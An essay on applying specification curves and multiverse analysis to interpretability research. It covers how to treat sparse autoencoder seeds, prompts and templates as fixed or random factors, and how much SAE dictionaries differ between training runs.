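# Separating seed and sampling variability from analytic choices in interpretability specification curves

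## Specification curves, dictionaries and the sources of variation

A specification curve plots the results of an analysis under every defensible combination of analytic choices. Social scientists developed it for findings that might depend on choices such as how to treat outliers or which regression model to use. Researchers have recently begun using it in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. Interpretability results also depend on many analytic choices, but they depend on random numbers too, so a result can change between runs even when the researcher makes the same choices.

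Suppose two analysts each want a list of the concepts that the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, represents. Each trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites the layer's activations (the numbers it computes for each piece of text) as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. That set is the SAE's dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. The analysts use the same training text in the same order, the same dictionary size (32,768 features) and the same settings. Their SAEs differ only in the random seed, the number used to generate the starting weights.

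Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such a pair of dictionaries. One dictionary has a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Their matching procedure paired it with a feature in the other dictionary for single characters or short fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Other features appear in both dictionaries, such as one for adverbs of frequency like "often".

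Suppose two analysts use different seeds to test whether this layer has a feature for country names in court citations. One would report the feature and the other probably would not. Neither could give a reason to prefer her own seed, which suggests that the difference is due to chance rather than a disagreement about method. But the seed is also a setting in a configuration file, next to the dictionary size and the learning rate, so anyone who builds a specification curve by looping over the settings will give the seed its own row.

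### How a specification curve works

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed the method in *Specification Curve* as a partial remedy for selective reporting. Their earlier paper, *False-positive psychology* (2011), used simulations and two experiments to show how easily flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data produces statistically significant evidence for effects that do not exist. This can happen without cheating, since each choice may be defensible on its own, but readers see only the few analyses reported and cannot tell how many others would have come out differently.

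The first of the method's three steps is to list the specifications. A specification is one complete combination of analytic choices that yields one result for the claim being tested. The researcher writes down every decision needed to get from the hypothesis to a numerical result, adds the reasonable options for each, and forms all the combinations. Simonsohn and colleagues keep a specification only if it fits the underlying theory, they expect it to be statistically valid, and it does not duplicate another. For example, taking the logarithm of x + 1 and taking the logarithm of x + 1.1 are for practical purposes the same analysis, so they include only one. Their main example is a disputed study which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions gave 1,728 specifications: which storms to leave out, how to score the femininity of a name, which covariates to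 include, which regression model to fit, and which form the effect should take.

The specifications must also share an estimand, the exact quantity that the claim is about. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) makes this a condition of multiverse analysis, since a change of question could otherwise produce differences between results.

Next the researcher runs every specification and plots the results. The upper panel shows the results in order of size. Below it, each option of each decision has a row, with a mark under every result that used the option. If an option's marks bunch at one end of the curve, that option goes with high or low results. An option whose marks are spread evenly probably matters little. In the hurricane example, the estimates run from one death fewer to twelve more, and the lower panel shows that an estimate below zero requires a rather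 odd combination of choices, including ordinary least squares regression, a control for the logarithm of damages and no control for the year. The last step is a joint test of whether the results are compatible with no effect.

The specification curve is one way to report a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run and report an analysis under all defensible choices. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) recommend "multiverse analysis" as an umbrella term for related methods that developed separately in several disciplines. They count the specification curve among the ways to plot a multiverse, along with histograms and tile plots. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) applied the practice to machine learning. They define a multiverse by a search space of reasonable choices and an evaluation function that maps each point to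 a number, such as the difference in test accuracy between two training algorithms. In the interpretability paper *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) planned a grid of 18,480 specifications of a single method, with the seed as one of its seven axes, and drew a specification curve from it.

Simonsohn and colleagues wanted the curve to distinguish two reasons why competent researchers reach different conclusions from the same data. The researchers may disagree about which analyses are valid, in which case they need more theory rather than more analysis. Or they may accept much the same set of analyses but have reported different ones. A curve largely settles that kind of disagreement, because both would draw nearly the same curve. The analysts with their two SAEs fit neither description, because they accept the same set of analyses and chose the same one, but still got different features.

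This could not happen in the hurricane study, because rerunning the same regression on the same storms gives the same coefficient. Chance enters such a study through the data, and each estimate has a standard error to account for it. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes the variability due to analytic decisions as something that standard errors do not reflect. Standard errors were therefore used for chance and the curve for choices. Training an SAE introduces chance into the analysis itself, so the two are no longer automatically separate.

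### Why one recipe can give many dictionaries

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list of feature strengths,

f = σ(Ex + b),

where E is a matrix of weights, b a vector of offsets and σ a function that leaves most entries of f at zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths,

x̂ = Df + c.

The columns of D are the features, and D as a whole is the dictionary. It usually has many more columns than x has entries, a property that mathematicians call overcompleteness. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a large body of text to make a loss small. In the classic version the loss is

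‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is the L1 penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The usual recipe also fixes the length of each column of D at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. A newer design, the TopK SAE, has no L1 penalty. Instead, σ keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

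The starting point of training can matter because the loss of an SAE is not convex. A loss is convex if, for any two settings of the weights, the loss at their midpoint is never higher than the average of their two losses. A convex loss has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. To see that the loss of an SAE is not convex, suppose we shuffle the features of a trained SAE, moving each row of E and each entry of b together with its column of D. The shuffled SAE computes the same function, so it has the same loss. If we average the weights of the original and the shuffled copy, every feature that moved becomes a blend of two unrelated features, which will generally reconstruct the activations badly. The midpoint then has a higher loss than either SAE, so the loss is not convex.

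Shuffling alone is harmless because the order of features carries no meaning, and Paulo and Belrose undo it by pairing up features before they compare dictionaries. But a non-convex loss can also have several low points, or local optima, whose features differ in substance. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss in small steps until it settles in one of these optima, and a different start may lead to a different one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between their dictionaries to this. *PhysSAE* (2026), a work on networks that solve the equations of physics, claims more generally that infinitely many overcomplete dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity objectives.

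A family of related activations can fill a plane inside the much larger space of all activations. A few directions are enough to cover the plane, and if the activations have no preferred axes within it, the SAE can rotate those directions within the plane with little increase in the loss. Two dictionaries may then share the plane but none of the directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the dependence on seeds is of this kind. If so, whether two runs disagree depends on whether the claim is about a single feature or about the subspace that several features span.

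### Circuit discovery in outline

The other kind of result that often ends up on such curves is a circuit, a subset of a model's components or connections said to produce a behaviour. A standard test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". The researcher pairs this clean prompt x with a corrupted prompt x′, in which, say, other names stand in place of these. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the importance of a component e for one such pair as

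S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)).

Here Mₑ(x′) is the activation of e on the corrupted prompt, and Y is a measure of the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, patches in the corrupted activation at one component, records how far the output moves, averages over many pairs of prompts and keeps the connections with the highest scores. GPT-2 small, an early language model used in much of this work, has 32,491 connections by Mahale's count. Exact patching needs separate runs for each one, so researchers commonly estimate the scores from gradients instead.

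Each connection's score is averaged over a particular sample of prompts, but the claim is usually about the behaviour in general, so Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. Applying a threshold to the scores makes the estimate more sensitive to the sample, because a connection that scores just above the threshold on one sample of prompts can score just below it on the next and drop out of the circuit.

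### What a seed controls

A seed is the starting number of a pseudo-random generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of "random" numbers. What the seed changes depends on what the code does with that sequence. In interpretability work it can be any of the following:

- The starting weights of the SAE. Paulo and Belrose vary these and nothing else.
- The order of the training data, and with it which activations shape the SAE early in training and which late.
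- The choice of prompts. In Mahale's grid the seed selects the prompts on which circuit discovery runs, and he warns against reading it as anything else.
- The noise that corrupts inputs. In some of their experiments Méloux and colleagues make the corrupted prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the model's representation of each token, so a new draw of noise gives a new x′ for the same x.
- The starting weights of the studied model itself. *PhysSAE* trains networks from several seeds and then three SAEs on each network, and keeps the two kinds of seed apart.

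These are separate factors, even when one line of a script sets them all. If changing the seed from 0 to 1 gives the SAE new starting weights and also draws new prompts, we can't tell which of the two changed the result. The word "seed" also refers to different things in different papers. Paulo and Belrose use nine seeds to train nine SAEs, each with its own dictionary, while Mahale uses five seeds to draw five samples of prompts. The spread across Mahale's seeds therefore doesn't measure how much dictionaries differ.

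Holding a seed fixed can also affect the results. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public SAE collection, started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features between Gemma Scope SAEs trained on neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed is probably part of the reason the matches were good.

### Choices, runs and prompts

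Results on a specification curve for interpretability can differ for three reasons. Run variation comes only from training the SAE again with the same recipe but a different seed. Prompt-sampling variation comes only from drawing different prompts from the same population. Analytic variation comes from choices an analyst could defend, such as the type of ablation (the method of knocking out a component) or the size of the dictionary.

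The distinction between sampling variability and analytic choice is easier to define than to apply. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the change in a circuit caused by a new batch of prompts from the change caused by rephrasing them. A new batch is clearly a matter of sampling, but a rephrasing could be either another draw from the possible ways of posing the task or a decision about what the task is. Corrupted prompts are similarly ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues list the choice of corruption among the data-related factors in their introduction, but count it as methodological when they define their stability measures. Both classifications are reasonable, because researchers choose the kind of corruption but not the particular noise it produces.

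Suppose an analyst has twelve defensible combinations of choices and trains five SAEs with different seeds for each. She can plot the sixty results as sixty specifications, or as twelve specifications with a spread of five around each. A reader of the first plot will attribute all the variation to the analytic choices, though some or most of it may come from the seeds. The right plot depends on what the claim is meant to cover. To know how much the two plots differ, she has to measure how much variation comes from each source.

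## Deciding whether a factor is a choice or a draw

The analyst with sixty results has to decide what kind of factor the seed is before she can choose between her two plots. She could treat seeds as specifications, as noise, or as a random factor to measure separately within each specification. She has to make the same decision about prompts, prompt templates and even the model she studies.

### Three positions on seeds

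The argument for treating seeds as specifications is that an analyst picks one, even if only by leaving the default in the script. She could also train five dictionaries and write up only the one with the most appealing features, and specification curves are meant to expose that kind of selection. Readers see a single dictionary, so a row for the seed would show them whether another seed would have changed the findings.

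Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman give some support to this position in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. They separate multiverses that criticise a published study from multiverses that try to answer a research question. A critic can reasonably include any analysis the original researchers might have run, even one with a different estimand, and rerunning a script with another seed surely qualifies. Bell and Kampman (2021) also come close to this position in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*. They propose that machine learning researchers report results for all reasonable hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), and they compare this to an earlier proposal to report the distribution of results over random seeds. But they only call the two similar in spirit, and a researcher can report a distribution over seeds without making each seed a specification.

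Those who regard seeds as noise would reply that Simonsohn and colleagues build the curve from reasonable options, and nobody can argue for seed 42 over seed 43. If the analyst goes from five seeds to fifty, the curve grows from 60 points to 600, but she still has only twelve defensible combinations of choices. Rohrer and colleagues warn that the sheer quantity of results in a multiverse can give readers a false sense of certainty, and adding seeds is an easy way to increase that quantity. On this view, she should average over the seeds, or train once per specification and count the seed's contribution as error. Bell and colleagues took the second approach in their machine learning multiverse. They trained one model for each configuration and fitted a surface to the results, with a noise term whose size they assumed to be the same for all configurations.

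That assumption may fail for dictionaries. Two specifications can have the same average over five seeds even though one gives nearly the same result each time and the other ranges from no effect to a large one. A reader would trust the two differently but couldn't distinguish them by their averages. This is the main argument for treating the seed as a random factor, which means training several runs within each specification and reporting their spread alongside their average. Bell and colleagues similarly suggest, as future work, modelling the variance separately for each configuration, which would give researchers a principled way to decide whether to add another run or a new configuration. Rohrer and colleagues think that the multiverse "points ultimately toward some sort of multilevel model", which here would estimate variation both between specifications and between the runs within them.

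Another reason to keep runs and specifications apart is that only the share of positive runs estimates a probability. If four of five seeds give a positive result, then four in five is a rough estimate of the chance that a new run would do so. If eight of twelve specifications give a positive result, the claim does not therefore have a two-thirds chance of being true, because nobody drew the twelve from a population and some may be better than others. Rohrer and colleagues, drawing on a survey of multiverse plots by Hall and colleagues, call this mistake an "illusion of probability". Each specification's result can instead be treated as a possibility, which a reader must take seriously if she accepts that specification. A curve of sixty points that mixes runs and specifications combines the two kinds of count, so "forty of sixty were positive" has no clear meaning.

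### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians call a factor fixed if its particular levels are of interest in themselves, as types of ablation usually are, and random if its levels are interchangeable draws from a population. The same factor can be either, depending on the conclusion someone wants to reach. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to treat the words used in an experiment as fixed or random.

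Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine two titles for one brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region reacts more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to three particular verbs. In the other, it reacts more to nouns than to verbs. The data could be identical, and most researchers would prefer the second title. But its claim extends to words that nobody tested, so it needs an analysis that treats words as a random factor. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert H. Clark criticised the practice of treating a handful of words in the statistics as the only words of interest and then drawing a conclusion about language.

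The mistake can inflate false-positive rates. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated language experiments to measure these rates for various tests. When a test allowed only for differences between people, or only for differences between items, the rate could in extreme cases be at least ten times the intended one. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed brain-imaging datasets and found that standard methods inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200% in most of them. They also judged that 63 of 100 randomly chosen experiments used several stimuli and clearly called for generalising beyond them.

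The standard brain-imaging model assumes that every noun produces the same response. If "desk" produces a strong response in everybody and "spoon" a weak one, adding participants gives a more precise estimate for those two words but no information about other nouns. The researcher becomes more confident about a difference that may be due to her choice of words. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, Westfall and colleagues found that allowing for these differences reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

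In interpretability, the dictionary corresponds to the words and the prompts to the participants. A researcher who tests one dictionary on ten thousand prompts learns a lot about that dictionary, but she has still sampled only one run. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argues more generally that psychologists routinely model people as a random factor but rarely do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly intend to generalise over those too.

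Some psychologists think Clark's warning applies less widely. Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who point out that experimenters often match items between conditions or rotate them through the conditions instead of sampling them independently. This removes much of the bias. The same is true of some interpretability experiments. If an analyst compares two types of ablation on the same five dictionaries, some of each dictionary's peculiarities cancel out. But nothing cancels if she estimates the size of an effect from a single dictionary.

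Treating a factor as random can also be a disadvantage when its levels hardly differ. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues where stimuli did not vary, the model with random stimuli agreed with the standard one at 32 and 64 stimuli, but at 16 it gave standardised effects about 18% smaller. An analyst with five seeds has even fewer levels, so she may lose some power without any benefit if the seed turns out not to matter.

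### Four tests for a factor

Four questions help to place a factor. They don't always give the same answer.

A factor is an analytic choice if an analyst could defend one of its levels against another. She could defend replacing a component's activation with its average rather than with zero, because the component may never take the value zero. She could also defend a larger dictionary, which takes more compute but may separate concepts that a smaller one merges. She couldn't defend one seed over another, or one random draw of corrupting noise or prompts. Picking prompts by hand is a choice, however, and *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* includes the selection of stimuli from a larger pool among the choices that experimenters make. If she keeps only prompts that the model completes correctly, that rule is also an analytic choice and needs a defence, but the prompts that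 pass it are still draws.

The same goes for seeds. An analyst might train five dictionaries and keep the one with the lowest loss. "Lowest loss of five" is a defensible rule, so she could put it on the curve next to "first run". But the winning seed is still a draw, because five new seeds would give a different winner and perhaps a different result. To measure run variation under this rule, she would have to repeat the whole five-seed procedure.

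*Are the levels interchangeable?* They are if swapping their labels would change nothing that we expect in advance. Seeds, noise draws and randomly drawn prompts meet this test. Types of ablation do not, and neither do dictionary sizes, which have an order. Seeds are interchangeable even though the dictionaries trained from them may be quite different, because we can't predict those differences from the seed labels. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* distinguishes repeating a measurement from presenting another stimulus. In its examples, researchers expect no differences between repetitions and don't want to generalise to further ones, whereas the stimuli are a sample of all those they want to draw conclusions about. Training another run looks like repeating a measurement because the training procedure hasn't changed, but for most claims it is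 more like presenting another stimulus.

*Does the variation shrink with more data or prompts?* Prompt-sampling variation does, and variation from noise draws shrinks as the analyst averages over more of them. Analytic variation does not, since two types of ablation that measure different things, or two dictionary sizes, could still disagree after a million prompts. Seeds behave like choices here. More prompts do nothing about run variation, and it can persist with more training too. What reduces it is more runs. If the effects of runs and prompts simply add, the average over R runs, all tested on the same n prompts, has the variance

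σ²(run)/R + σ²(prompt)/n.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 between runs and 0.5 between prompts. With one run and 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.01 + 0.0025), or about 0.11. Increasing the number of prompts to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.10, while adding three runs on the original 100 prompts lowers it to 0.07. This question is therefore good for finding out which sample is too small, but it doesn't reliably tell choices from draws.

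One test is whether the claim is about the average over the factor's levels. An average over prompts passes if the claim concerns a task rather than a list of sentences, and an average over noise draws passes if the claim concerns that kind of noise. An average over two types of ablation usually doesn't describe an experiment anyone would want to run, and an average over dictionary sizes depends on which sizes the analyst happened to list. For seeds, the answer depends on the claim. The average over runs is useful to someone who wants to know what a training recipe tends to produce, but not to someone working with one particular dictionary.

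### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain decisions

Psychologists have a related framework for deciding what belongs in a multiverse. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers call alternatives "arbitrary" or "reasonable" with little guidance on how to tell. They describe three ways in which alternatives can fail to be equivalent, and each has a counterpart in interpretability:

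- The alternatives may measure the same thing unequally well. An SAE that reconstructs activations badly is probably a worse guide to what a layer represents than one that reconstructs them well.
- They may estimate different effects. Ablating one feature and ablating the whole layer are not two ways to measure one quantity.
- They may differ in power or precision, as when one specification uses 50 prompts and another 5,000.

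A decision is of Type E (equivalence) if there is good reason to think the alternatives are equivalent in practice, so that results should differ only through sampling variability or quirks of the data. Del Giudice and Gangestad would build the multiverse from these decisions. A decision is of Type N (non-equivalence) if some alternatives are objectively better justified, in which case the multiverse should exclude the worse ones. A decision is of Type U (uncertainty) if there is no compelling reason to expect either, or if the alternatives probably differ but nobody knows which is better. For Type U decisions, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend examining the alternatives separately in an openly exploratory analysis.

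They are strict about this because a few bad alternatives can affect most of the specifications. Five decisions with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option is better justified for each decision, only one of the 32, about 3%, is fully justified. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%.

Del Giudice and Gangestad show how poorly justified analyses can hide a real effect. They simulate a study of whether inflammation causes depression, with a true direct effect of 0.20 and 300 participants. Combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of covariates and four rules for outliers gives 1,216 specifications. Their median effect is 0.01 and only 27% are significant, so a reader could easily conclude that there is no effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad then keep only the alternatives they can justify. They remain unsure whether fatigue is a consequence of both inflammation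 and depression or mediates the effect of inflammation on depression, so they build a separate multiverse of six specifications for each possibility. Under the correct assumption, all six effects are significant and lie between 0.14 and 0.16, below 0.20 because the measures of inflammation are imperfect. Under the wrong assumption, the effects are around zero.

A badly chosen covariate can hide an effect by shifting the estimate in a particular direction. New seeds would not do this, because each one gives another draw from the same distribution. Fifty seeds may widen the curve, but they don't move its centre away from the recipe's average result.

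By design, then, the seed is about as clear a Type E decision as one could find, and a literal reading of the framework would put every seed on the curve. The number of points that seeds contribute would then depend on the analyst's budget, because she can add seeds for as long as she can pay for training. The Type E decision about outliers in the simulation, by contrast, is a choice between three common cut-offs that other analysts would recognise.

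Two runs may also not be interchangeable measures of the same thing. Psychologists can often improve a measurement by adding several measures together. Del Giudice and Gangestad calculate that if each of four indicators correlates at 0.60 with a trait, their sum correlates with it at 0.83, because the indicators share the trait and their errors partly cancel. Pooling would work for dictionaries too if each run learned the same features with small errors. But if one dictionary has a feature for country names in court citations and another doesn't, that feature can't be pooled across them. "The effect of ablating this feature" then refers to something different in each dictionary, or to nothing at all. Seeds can therefore be equivalent for a claim about how well dictionaries reconstruct activations but not for a claim about one named feature. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right that runs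 often share subspaces, seeds are closer to equivalent for a claim about a subspace.

Rohrer and colleagues doubt that researchers can apply the framework consistently. Sorting decisions into types takes knowledge of both the field and statistics, and uncertain cases are probably common. Unless researchers commit to a classification in advance, they may call alternatives equivalent when it suits their result. Even honest researchers may end up with different multiverses. As an example, Rohrer and colleagues cite Orben and Przybylski, who concluded from a specification curve that any link between teenagers' well-being and digital technology is small. Twenge and colleagues made their own curve from the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Researchers can more easily agree that seeds are equivalent before training, because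 this follows from how a random generator works. They are more likely to disagree about what the claim covers.

### One claim with three estimands

Suppose the analyst claims that a feature for country names in court citations helps the model complete those citations. She ablates the feature and records how much worse the model's predictions become. She combines three dictionary sizes with four types of ablation to get twelve specifications, and runs each one five times.

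If the claim is about one released dictionary, the run and the dictionary size are fixed, which leaves four results, one for each type of ablation. Other seeds are irrelevant, even if no other run has such a feature. This modest claim can be useful, for example to someone who plans to monitor the model with that dictionary. The prompts are still a random factor, since the monitor has to work on untested text.

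If the claim is about dictionaries made by this recipe, the run is random. The recipe includes the dictionary size, so she has four specifications with five runs each, or twenty results. If three of the five runs under one specification have a recognisable feature for these country names, the estimated share is 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/5), or about 0.22. Rohrer and colleagues use this formula as an example of a useful rule that understates uncertainty because it ignores measurement error. She can make such errors when she decides whether two features match.

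She also has to decide what to do with the two runs that lack the feature. If ablation has an average effect of 0.30 in the three runs that have it, leaving out the other two gives 0.30 and counting them as zero gives 0.18. The first number estimates the average effect in runs that have the feature, and the second estimates the average effect in a new run, which may not have it. These are different estimands, so she should not put them on the same curve as if they were two ways of handling missing data.

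The most ambitious version of the claim is that the layer represents country names in court citations separately and that the model uses that representation. This is a claim about the model, so the recipe and the run are both instruments for studying it. All sixty results are relevant, grouped as twelve specifications with five runs each. A run without the feature does not show that the model lacks the representation, since the SAE may have missed it or divided it among other features. If the sparsity penalty makes every run miss a certain kind of concept, adding seeds will not reveal the error. More runs give a more precise answer about the recipe, but only other recipes or other methods can show whether that answer depends on the recipe or method used.

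Mixing these versions can make a result look less stable than it is. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute in political science over multiverse analyses by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who reported that results varied widely. When Auspurg reanalysed the work with one clear estimand, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variability. A curve that combines results about a released dictionary with results about a recipe would be open to the same criticism.

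### Hard cases

Prompt templates are harder to classify than prompts. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a researcher can draw the names at random from a list, and the names are clearly interchangeable. The sentence around them is a template that someone had to write, and she might defend one template over another because it is more natural or because the model does the task better with it. If she wrote three templates by hand, it is hard to name the population they came from, and three would be too few to estimate its variance well. It is then safer to treat them as fixed and show the result for each. But if the claim is about the task in any wording, templates should be a random factor with many levels, which she could get by sampling from a large collection or by generating sentences with a set procedure. Prompts are nested within templates, so a thousand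 prompts that differ only in their names are still a sample of one template.

A public dictionary, such as one from Gemma Scope, is one draw when the claim is about the recipe or the model. An analyst can have good reasons for using it, because she doesn't have to train her own and her results will be comparable with other people's. But these reasons would apply equally if DeepMind had released a run from another seed. If ten groups find the same feature in the dictionary, they have repeated the test with new prompts and methods, but on the same run. Comparing it with another laboratory's public dictionary doesn't isolate run variation either, because the recipe will usually differ too. Isolating run variation requires training new runs with the original recipe.

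The seed of the studied model is normally a fixed factor. Its values are interchangeable, like those of an SAE's seed, but the claim is usually about one particular model, and the SAE is only the instrument. For example, people use GPT-2 small with the weights that OpenAI released, and an average over models that nobody has trained would not tell them how that one works. The model's seed becomes a random factor when the claim is about an architecture or a way of training, for example that models trained on this data tend to develop a certain circuit. The analyst then needs several models, with several SAE runs on each, as in *PhysSAE*, and cannot substitute more SAEs on a single model.

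The table lists each factor's usual status and a claim that would change it. It leaves out the kind of corruption, whose status researchers dispute.

| Factor | Usual status | Claim that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the SAE | Random | A claim about one released dictionary fixes the run |
| Dictionary size and other recipe settings | Fixed, as choices on the curve | A claim about a single recipe leaves only one level of each |
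| Public dictionary | Fixed | A claim about its recipe or about the model makes it one draw among many |
| Prompts from one template | Random | A claim about a particular list, such as a benchmark, fixes them |
| Prompt template | Fixed, with a result for each | A claim about the task in any wording makes it random |
| Noise draw in a corrupted prompt | Random | A claim about one particular corrupted input fixes it |
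| Type of ablation | Fixed, as a choice on the curve | A claim that defines the effect by one type of ablation leaves only that type |
| Seed of the studied model | Fixed | A claim about an architecture or a way of training makes it random |

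## How much dictionaries differ between training runs

An analyst who treats the seed as a random factor needs to know roughly how much runs of the same recipe differ. If they hardly differed, she could train only one dictionary per specification and lose little. Published estimates of the share of features that two runs have in common range from 30% to over 90%. Differences in recipe explain part of this range, and differences in the rule for deciding when two features are the same may also contribute.

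### Matching two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose pair up the features of two dictionaries by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Each feature has two directions to compare, its row of the encoder matrix E and its column of the decoder matrix D.

The pairing comes from the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. Suppose feature A1 in one dictionary has cosine similarities of 0.9 with feature B1 and 0.8 with feature B2 in the other, and feature A2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two features. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total similarity of 1.0, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.6. The algorithm returns the second pairing, so a feature doesn't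 always get its nearest neighbour, although Paulo and Belrose found that it usually does.

This method gives every feature a partner, even if nothing in the other dictionary resembles it. Paulo and Belrose therefore match the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately. They call a feature shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, their two Pythia 160M dictionaries share 42% of their features. The rule separates two fairly distinct clusters of cosines, one of close matches and one of poor ones. A blog post by EleutherAI, their research group, reports about 53% for two TopK SAEs.

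Some of the unshared features are still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose used an automated pipeline to write an explanation of each feature and to score, from 0 to 1, how well the explanation predicts where the feature is active. The average score was 0.72. The feature for country names in Supreme Court citations scored 0.87, even though its similarity to its partner was only 0.10. This pair is not typical, because they picked it for having one good explanation and one poor one. Features that recur in more runs tend to score higher, but many that appear in only one run also score well. An analyst who trains a single dictionary therefore probably misses some interpretable features.

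Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero. The 35% probably includes some features that recur occasionally as well as those that almost never do. For example, if each new run has a 20% chance of containing some feature, that feature will be missing from eight runs with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

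The lowest estimate comes from Llama 3 8B, the largest model that Paulo and Belrose tested. Two dictionaries for this model, each with about 131,000 features, share only 30% of them. The Pythia dictionaries also have a different number of features, so model size may not be the cause.

All these comparisons keep the training data in the same order, which isolates the effect of the starting weights. An analyst who retrains an SAE will often change the order too, so her runs might differ more. The Gemma Scope SAEs all started from one seed. If an analyst used several of them, with different dictionary sizes, as specifications and found that they agreed well, she couldn't tell whether the agreement came from the model or from related starting weights.

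### Reappearance in 96 runs

With only two runs, a feature either has a match or doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features of which 64 are active at a time. The runs differed only in their starting weights. This was enough to estimate a reappearance probability for each feature, the chance that an independent run contains a similar one. They chose one run as the anchor and compared each of its features with the other N = 95 runs:

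p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7].

Here eᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i in the anchor, and eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the decoder direction of feature j in run k. The bracket is 1 if run k has at least one feature within the threshold and 0 otherwise, so p̂ᵢ is the share of the other runs in which feature i reappears. This rule does not use the encoder, and it allows two anchor features to match the same feature in another run. One-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched features (Jaccard index 0.978).

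The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, so we should expect to find about 75% of one dictionary's features in a new run. Paulo and Belrose's comparable figure was 42%. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and smaller dictionaries, took activations from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output) rather than from a single component's output, and required only the decoder directions to match.

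Features also vary widely around the mean. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their comparison of SAE types, about 52% of the features were stable under this recipe, 10% were unstable, and 38% were in between. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to the spelling of words. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" occurred in 4% of the explanations of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy using the explanations alone, though the test set had only 100 features.

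To find out how much unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of features. They switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are less active. They measured how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reconstruction replaced its activations. Switching off even a large number of unstable features did little damage to either, and much less than switching off far fewer stable ones. Two dictionaries may therefore differ in many features and still perform similarly overall.

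An unstable feature can still matter to a claim about that feature. The test averages over general text, where court citations are rare, so a feature for country names in those citations could be essential for completing them yet barely affect the average loss. To test a claim about that feature, she would have to measure its effect on the citations themselves.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, yet many automatic explanations still scored well. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, likewise conclude that high explanation scores don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned. Reappearance is therefore useful additional evidence, because it indicates that training GPT-2 produced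 something that SAEs find repeatedly, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses it.

### Different directions in the same subspace

If a feature does not reappear in a new run, the new dictionary may not capture that part of the activations at all, or it may represent that part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for evidence of the second possibility by comparing the subspaces that the unstable features span.

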